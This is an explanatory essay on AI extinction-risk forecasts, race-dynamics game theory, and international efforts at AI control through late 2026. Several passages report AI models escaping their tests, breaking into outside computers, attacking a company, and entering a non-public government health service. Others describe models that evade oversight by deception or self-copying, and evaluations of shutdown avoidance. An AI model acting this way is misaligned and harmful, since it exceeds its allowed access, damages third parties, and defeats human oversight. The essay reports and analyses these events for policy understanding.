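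The groups expected fairly similar things to happen by 2030. They disagreed mostly about the decades after that, and about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics gave more weight to the past, in which technology has usually changed the world slowly and predictions of doom have failed. The worried group thought the past was a poor guide to machines more intelligent than people. Both sides looked for a question that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

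In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. But some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident. This disagreement resembles the dispute over whether people would have several chances to stop a dangerous system, and it is easier to test than a general attitude to the past, because governments have already had some smaller incidents to react to.

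People also disagree about whether current methods will produce AI powerful enough to take over. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Someone with that view can accept every argument about misaligned superintelligence and still think an AI takeover this century is improbable. The survey was conducted before AI solved several famous problems in mathematics, and respondents might answer differently now.

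### Who chooses to answer

Surveys disagree partly because of who ends up in them. The 59 safety leaders chose their careers partly because they already thought the danger was serious. People who concluded it was negligible chose other work, so a survey of safety leaders would find high estimates whether or not the danger was real. Surveys of people who build AI have the opposite bias. Somebody who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone is less likely to spend years making it more capable, and those who do build it may find it uncomfortable, or expensive, to believe they are putting the world at risk.

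Superforecasters have no such stake, but their record comes mainly from questions whose answers could be checked within a year or two. Expecting little change usually works well on such questions. That habit could mislead them about a technology that improves as quickly as AI has, although it has also kept them from believing many predictions of disaster that proved false.

Low response rates also make the survey results less certain. In the 2023 survey, 47% of those who received the first extinction question put the probability at 10% or more. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, the true share would be about 7%. If they would all have answered 10% or more, it would be about 92%. Both extremes are very unlikely, and Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias when they compared how readily different groups replied. The London survey had a response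 rate of 7.6%, so nonresponse could have skewed its results even more.

### The average and the typical answer

The first extinction question in the 2023 survey has a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and news stories can make the result sound reassuring or alarming by choosing which to report. A few high answers can cause a gap this large. If ten researchers answered 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 70%, the median would be 5%, because the two middle answers are both 5%, and the mean would be 16.2%. The two highest answers would make up 71% of the total. If the highest answer were 10% instead of 70%, the mean would drop to 10.2% and the median would still be 5%.

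The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks, but there is a case for using the mean to decide how much to spend on prevention. A government that considered all ten equally likely to be right should average their probabilities, since it has no reason to ignore the two who see the greatest danger. But a few careless answers can raise the mean a lot. In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people often use "50%" to say that they have no idea. On a question about extinction, each such answer adds ten times as much to the mean as a considered 5%.

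### What the numbers are worth

Forecasters can show they are reliable by making many predictions and comparing them with what happens. For example, a weather service's forecasts of a 30% chance of rain are reliable if it rains on about 30% of those days. Nobody can check estimates of the chance of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and could happen only once.

Waiting will not do much to settle the disagreement either. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and an observer considers them equally credible. The first expert is giving humanity a 90% chance of surviving the decade and the second a 99.9% chance. If humanity does survive, the observer's confidence in the second expert should rise only from 50% to 0.999 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 53%.

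The answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they would be able to do every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, but the forecasts for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. They also cite a finding by the tournament's researchers that college-educated members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events. Experts who are used to working with numbers may be less easily influenced, but they are probably not immune.

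Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check, and many have been too cautious. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. No AI had written such a novel by then, so their answers implied that the mathematics would come in the 2040s at the earliest. AI solved such a problem in 2026. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Models reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

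The 2026 panel has already had a similar experience. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), forecasters predicted how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. More than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened in less than three weeks.

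Experts and superforecasters have both raised their expectations of AI. Among the 264 who rated its likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters raised their ratings about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. The superforecasters are therefore no longer more skeptical than the experts, at least about what AI will be able to do.

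People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its danger. When the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how much long-term risk they saw. Still, the panel's experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely as slow progress. Anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress has good reason to raise it, but someone who expected rapid progress all along and thinks people will keep control anyway has learned much less from these mistakes.

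The probabilities are too rough to rank dangers precisely, but some decisions do not need precision. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of a new AI safety institute in 2026 although he did not know how worried he ought to be. He points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% amounts to about 31 million expected deaths, so both they and the worried experts should be willing to pay for safety research.

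People may reasonably disagree about giving up the benefits of AI for years, because a pause that delayed new medicines could look foolish if the risk is 0.38% and obviously right if it is 25%. The choice also depends on how much risk they would accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, an Institute for Security and Technology survey of American national security professionals, found that 61% put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. They answered before the break-ins by AI models in July 2026.

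## Why control is thought to need cooperation between countries

The security professionals in that survey weighed the danger of AI against the danger of losing the lead to another country. Many researchers think no country can resolve this trade-off alone, because each country's safety depends on what its rivals do.

### How one country's risk reaches the others

The argument begins with the fact that harm from AI can cross borders. A pandemic would spread whoever started it, and the models that escaped from American companies' tests in July 2026 could as easily have broken into computers abroad. In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) contrast this with climate change, where every country's efforts add to the total. They argue that AI safety depends on the worst-governed country, because "a single breakout algorithm could cause untold damage". This is true of any country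 able to build or copy a dangerous system, but it goes a little too far as a general claim, since a careless country with no advanced AI can't do much harm.

The country that develops AI also keeps most of the gains but bears only part of the risk. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, of which only about 3.4 million would be American, because about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. A government that counted only its own citizens would ignore the other 96% of expected deaths.

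Models and know-how also spread across borders. Meta's Llama-1 leaked online within days of its release in 2023. Yang (2026) reports in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, grew from a small minority to a majority between February and September 2026. If a country bans its own companies from building a risky model, people there may still use a foreign one.

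If only one country slows AI development, the danger remains and another may take the lead. Bremmer and Suleyman thought Washington and Beijing both saw a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament".

### A race in numbers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces this problem to a game between two countries. Without knowing the other's choice, each country must choose either to develop AGI carefully or to race, which means going faster by spending less on safety.

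Suppose getting AGI first is worth 100 to a country and getting it second is worth 20. If both countries behave the same way, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that races alone has an 80% chance. If either country races, both lose 10 on average from accidents and misuse. Two careful countries then get 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 each, while a country that races alone gets 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10 = 74. Each cell of the table lists country A's result first.

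| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **A races** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If B is careful, A gets 74 by racing and 60 by being careful. If B races, A gets 50 by racing and 26 by being careful. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 50 each, although both would get 60 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

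The temptation to race is the lone racer's extra chance of winning multiplied by the gap between the two prizes, here 0.3 × 80 = 24. Abraham and colleagues show that the dilemma lasts only while the shared loss is smaller than this. Fear of extinction can make the loss larger. Suppose extinction would cost each country 1,000 and racing makes it 4 percentage points more likely. The expected loss is then 40 instead of 10:

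| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| **A races** | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

A country with a careful rival now does worse by racing, because it gets 44 instead of 60. An agreement to be careful can therefore last as long as each side believes the other is keeping it. But a careful country with a racing rival gets −4 and could get 20 by racing too, so either country can start racing again just because it suspects the other of doing so.

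Racing looks attractive again to someone who thinks countries would recover from the worst case. If each country would lose 200 in such a disaster, a 4% chance of it is an expected loss of only 8. Restraint would become stable only if racing raised the chance of disaster by more than 12 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for extinction. One country's belief that the damage will mostly happen elsewhere is enough to make both race. If A expects to lose 10 and B expects to lose 40, A gains by racing whatever B does. B then gets 20 if it races and −4 if it doesn't, so it races as well.

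*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to the choice between building superintelligence and leaving it unbuilt. Building it while the other side holds back is a bad bet if

probability of doom > 1 / (1 + how many times worse doom is than victory is good)

If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers exceeds the threshold only for someone who considers doom more than 19 times as bad as victory is good. One reader objected that leaders might value victory very highly, since superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

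In both games, a second racer adds no danger once the first is racing. That may be wrong, because an AI system built by the country in second place could also escape. In the RAND example, if each country that raced added a separate loss of more than 24, each would do best to be careful whatever its rival did.

Countries can also revise their choices every year, which lets them punish cheating. In this example, the payoffs in the first table apply when AGI arrives. Each year until then, each country earns 5 if both are careful and 4 if both race, while a lone racer earns 8. Any cheating ends the agreement for good. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, keeping the agreement is worth 105 in total and breaking it is worth 92. If the chance is 50%, keeping it is worth 65 and breaking it is worth 68. Countries will therefore find it easier to agree while AGI seems distant.

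### Why knowledge and fear may not slow a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the first AI. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

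A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which resembles the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If nobody knows how skilled any team is, each of the n teams gives up safety until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra danger. This happens at

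safety = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The table gives the chance of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2, so that the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between five teams cuts the figure in the first row from 60% to 20%. Knowing more about the teams' skill can also make a disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. But knowing everyone's skill is not always worse than knowing only one's own, especially when enmity is low. All teams in this model are equally hostile and cannot make agreements, so it describes what cooperation would have to prevent but cannot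 show whether cooperation would work.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a gloomier result. The race has already begun, and each of two countries is deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other does. If the AGI is safe, the first country gets its whole value. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer the same disaster:

payoff for going first = chance of safety × value − chance of disaster × loss − cost

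payoff for going second = −(chance of disaster × loss)

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether a country deploys AGI first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose AGI is worth 50, costs 10 to deploy and is 80% likely to be safe, and each country would lose 200 in a disaster. Going first gives an expected payoff of 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, while going second gives −40, so the country deploys its AGI even though it expects a net loss.

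Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region", which runs from 12.5 to 62.5 in this example. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000, the region would run from 12.5 to 262.5, so the prospect of a worse disaster would not make countries wait and could even hurry them. A country that thinks its own AGI is 80% safe and its rival's is 70% safe has an extra reason to go first, worth 10% of the loss. The people most afraid of a disaster may therefore feel the strongest need to race, if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

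The argument is weak because it assumes that the rival will deploy. If both countries wait, neither loses anything, and a payoff of 0 is better than −10. Tan explains why a race might continue once each side expects the other to finish it, but an agreement that both sides trusted could change that expectation.

Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster would not slow the race, because winning would be worth just as much. Early evidence is mixed. The July break-ins led OpenAI to pause some training, and several company heads later called for a slowdown, but President Trump refused, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*.

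### Inspectors, trade and sabotage

In the first table, a lone racer gets 14 points more than a careful country with a careful rival. Each of the main proposals would reduce this temptation in a different way:

| Proposal | What it would change | Change needed to make restraint stable |
|---|---|---|
| Trade penalties | The lone racer's payoff of 74 | A penalty of more than 14 |
| Sharing the benefits | The gap of 80 between first and second prize | A gap below about 33 |
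| Sabotage | The lone racer's 80% chance of winning | A chance below 62.5% |
| Inspection | What each country knows about the other | Not enough by itself |

Inspection alone fails here because a country would still gain by racing even if it could see that its rival was being careful. Inspection becomes useful when both countries fear a large enough loss, as in the second table, or when cheating brings a penalty.

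The best-known proposal for inspection is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The new body would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their deployment. Companies could adopt some of its rules voluntarily before any treaty existed. The three also suggested that governments might merge the leading projects or agree on a maximum yearly rate of progress.

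Bremmer and Suleyman doubted that nuclear arms control was a good model, because private companies control AI and anyone can copy software. They proposed three bodies. A scientific panel would assess the risks of AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A second body would manage the rivalry between the US and China, perhaps with a third party monitoring chips and data centres. A "Geotechnology Stability Board" would respond to crises and could order dangerous models removed from the internet. Companies would sign the agreements too, but governments would keep a veto.

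Including companies makes sense because they understand the systems best, but Suleyman ran an AI company when he proposed it. Removing a model also has limited use, because people may already have downloaded it.

Johnson and colleagues expected authoritarian governments to refuse to cooperate and wanted democracies to play "economic hardball". According to Project Syndicate, this would mean admitting only products that fully complied with safeguards against surveillance. That could influence a company that needs foreign customers, but it would have much less effect on a secret military project or on a government that valued winning the AI race more than its exports.

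Sharing the benefits of AGI would instead make coming second less frightening. Tan discusses a "windfall clause", a binding promise by the winner to share its profits. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 200, the second country would need to receive about 44% of the value of AGI before the first had no reason to deploy too early. It is hard to see who would make a country with superintelligence keep such a promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest making AI infrastructure more resilient. This would not depend on a rival's generosity, and countries that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to race.

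*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers without a treaty. A government that saw a rival nearing dominance could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs or attack its power supply. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre, as in Yudkowsky's plan. The paper calls this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It argues that developers could not easily hide, because an underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

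In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence promising but think it would delay advanced AI without stopping it permanently. They warn that it could lead to war, because if developers learned to defend their projects against hackers, missiles might be the only way left to threaten them. In the simplest game in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the two countries end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

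A government would also need to know which projects justified an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want countries to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they can tell a rival's attempt to build superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

### What inspectors could and could not check

Compliance with an agreement is easiest to verify by monitoring chips. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, many of which are made in Taiwan. Governments could record who buys them, track shipments and require built-in software that reports each chip's location. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they are visible to satellites and use a lot of electricity. An inspector who knew a site's chip count and power use could estimate the largest training run it could complete.

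It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. The same data centre can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and companies and armies will not want foreigners reading their code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the developer was following the rules. They admit this is speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspector. If it worked, it would also help with the problem Armstrong and colleagues found, because countries would learn whether a rival was being careful without learning how far ahead it was.

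Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm countries while AGI is distant, because each can see that it has time. But a country that learns its rival is about to build AGI may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

Inspectors would struggle most with trained models and better algorithms. A thief can carry a model on a few storage drives, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for training. If efficiency triples every year, as one estimate cited by Federal Reserve economists suggests, a run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. An agreement with a fixed chip limit would soon miss dangerous projects, so the limit would have to keep falling.

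### Objections to global control

Project Syndicate reports that Soros thought regulation would have to be enforceable worldwide, because countries have powerful incentives to cheat, but considered this unattainable while open and closed societies were in conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues are also doubtful about a voluntary halt once AI becomes dangerous, because armies want the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking.

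This objection is strong against rules on how people everywhere use AI, but weaker against limits on the largest training runs. Few countries can carry out such runs, and the most important agreement would be between two of them. Countries also don't need to catch every violation if they can detect a large one before it produces a decisive lead.

Other people think the safest course is for a responsible country to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this view. In its model, when every team knows how skilled the others are, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, so a team that is far ahead can be careful. But a country that tries to build such a lead gives its rival a reason to speed up. The lead may also be too short to help much. Free models trail the best closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, while Dario Amodei wants an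 extra year or two for alignment research.

Amodei's call for a slowdown also shows why China might be suspicious. In the same essay, he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". China's foreign ministry dismissed such calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The US already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so a joint slowdown could look like a way to preserve the American lead. An offer that also relaxed some of these restrictions, or shared some of the benefits, would be more convincing to China but harder to win support for in Washington.

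The most troubling objection is that an authority strong enough to control AI everywhere could become dangerous. A single organisation in charge of all advanced AI would have no foreign rivals to restrain it. An agency that only inspects and has no powerful AI of its own is therefore much safer than a joint project to build superintelligence.

Even an inspection agency might need more and more power. At the rate of progress above, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 15 in eight years. Inspectors can watch a few hundred giant data centres without intruding on most people's lives, but to look for 15 chips they would have to search ordinary offices and homes. Altman and his co-authors thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Bremmer and Suleyman accepted that "some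 level of online censorship will be necessary".

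## What governments have agreed so far

Since 2023, governments have mostly signed non-binding declarations on AI. They have also written one treaty on AI and human rights, and the US and China have agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about AI incidents. No government has agreed to limit its own AI development or to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### Four summits

The British government held the first summit on the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and mentioned problems of control as well as misuse. The signatories promised to study the risks together, but accepted that their approaches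 "may differ".

The declaration was not binding, but the summit had practical results. Britain and the US set up the first government institutes for testing frontier models, and the participants commissioned a scientific report on AI safety. A smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, also agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The commitments come closer than any other summit document to a promise to stop development, but each company sets its own limit and judges its own compliance. By March 2025, METR counted 12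 companies with published policies. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were inadequate, because stopping alone would achieve little while rivals continued.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, signed a separate statement in Seoul about "severe risks". It described models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves, which was more specific than anything in the Bletchley text.

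France and India chaired the Paris summit of February 2025, which paid much more attention to investment and access to AI than earlier summits had. About 60 countries, including China, signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The US and Britain declined for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, while the British government complained that the statement included too little on national security and how global governance would work.

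In February 2026 about 90 countries and international organisations, including the US, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit. The declaration was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The US could still endorse the declaration because it required so little.

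### How the International AI Safety Report works

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the staff who run it. About 100 experts contribute to each full edition. They summarise published research and send drafts to outside reviewers and to a panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The panel can criticise the text, but Bengio and the writers decide what it says. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

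People often compare the International AI Safety Report to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments have different roles in the two. They approve the climate panel's summary line by line, so they cannot easily dispute it later. With the AI report, they agree only to nominate experts and receive the result. The AI report also makes no policy recommendations. As a result, it can state plainly where researchers disagree, and no government has to accept its findings. According to Time, the US withheld its support from the second edition.

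### The human rights treaty and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The US, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Countries that ratify it must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

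The treaty takes effect once five countries ratify it, but too few had done so by the end of 2025. Even in force, it would do little about the dangers in the previous sections. It exempts national security, defence, and most research and development. It also lets each country choose how to deal with private companies, which train nearly all frontier models. The EU's AI Act does more, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". But EU members already had a common parliament and court to make and enforce such a law.

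The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 people who serve as individuals and write a yearly summary of the evidence on non-military AI. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can give orders to governments or companies. Their main advantage over the summits is that every UN member can take part. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries approved them and only the US and Paraguay voted against.

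In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei suggested starting with a rule every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to check that others were keeping their promises, and finally build a global alert system. The first step should be easy, because a 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons. But that treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it, so the second step, checking compliance, matters much more.

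Some people at the meeting disagreed with what the companies wanted. Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that when OpenAI's models attacked his company that summer, his team tried to defend itself with closed American models. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model. He thought the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Countries that fear being shut out have a similar reason to distrust an agreement written by the leading developers.

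### The US and China before the September summit

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 opened new channels for discussion. According to Fudan University (2026), the visit brought AI into a more pragmatic framework, but specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

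In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Within days, news emerged that China and the US were planning a dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought the US wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining an advantage.

Expectations were low for the summit between Trump and Xi that September. In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the researcher Samm Sacks considered a formal agreement nearly impossible but unnecessary at that stage. She argued that the two leaders could make room for later work by acknowledging that AI was a risk to both countries.

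On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American limits on chip exports. Leaving them out probably made the talks easier to start, since relaxing those limits was one of Xi's main requests. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so economic officials were handling AI safety alongside tariffs.

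In public, Trump opposed new limits. He told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, September 24, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added that the Department of Justice was enough of a safeguard, writing "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Prosecutors can punish a company after a crime, but not after a disaster that kills everyone, and they have no power over a Chinese laboratory.

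A few hours later Xi, standing beside Trump, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". China presents itself as more cooperative than the United States, which makes its diplomats' work at the UN easier. But Xi did not offer to slow Chinese development, so Trump was partly right to claim that China shared his position.

### The agreement and the November round

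On September 25 and 26, the United States and China announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" according to the American announcement and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one. The White House called the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", while China called it the AI Dialogue. The American name does not mean that the talks are only about machines far more capable than people.

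Neither announcement contained a limit on AI or a penalty for staying silent. In early October the account 玉渊谭天, which has links to China's state broadcaster, set out in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* what the November round could settle. The two sides could define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could also decide which incidents each must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if one fails to report. The account also wanted more countries to have a voice.

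Bessent had a somewhat different agenda. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he expected to discuss human authority over important decisions and checks on advanced systems before their release. Both sides wanted to discuss incident reports, but by November 17 neither had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning.

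The channel's usefulness would depend on these details. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Without a threshold, it is unclear whether Washington should have told Beijing, and a channel between two countries would give Australia no right to be told. Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about, and OpenAI took weeks to understand what its models were doing that summer.

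Christopher LaRoche warned, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The US and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem. In 1971, eight years after setting up a hotline, they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. It was fairly clear which incidents they had to report. Such communication also depends on both governments being willing to talk, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

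It is unclear whether the November round took place. On October 8, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked for a date, referred reporters to the responsible department. On November 24, Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that the round was still due that month. No public account of a separate meeting had appeared by early December.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Trump again opposed global regulation but acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi again asked for coordination on safety. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation, but its account describes no specific mechanism.

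Back in Washington, Bessent announced a more substantial result, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of this promise. One covers "any military decisions", while the other covers only major operations and would let a drone choose its own target in a skirmish. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

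Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. After the talks, both countries wanted to win as much as before. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

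### What nuclear inspection had that AI lacks

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the US proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. China could make a similar objection to an AI slowdown that preserves the American lead.

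The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had a much smaller task. It helped countries use nuclear energy and inspected their civilian nuclear material. Its inspections became widespread after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspectors. In return they got access to civilian technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade, but nine have it today.

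This was possible because Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them. They could also offer help with civilian reactors, which were valuable and hard for a country to build alone. AI allows a similar trade to some extent, because most countries cannot train a frontier model and might accept inspection in exchange for access. Open models weaken the offer, since countries can download something nearly as good for free.

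Nuclear material is unusually easy to count. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors look for material that has gone missing. This method wouldn't reveal that someone had copied an AI model, because the original would still be there. Chips are a closer equivalent to nuclear material, though better algorithms keep reducing the number a dangerous project needs.

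But the treaty let the leading nuclear powers keep their weapons, while an agreement on frontier AI would have to restrict the leaders. The closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the US and the Soviet Union scrapped their medium-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch their factories. They signed it four decades into the Cold War, when both had far more weapons than they needed, whereas neither the US nor China thinks it has more AI than it needs.

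### What made the ozone treaty easy

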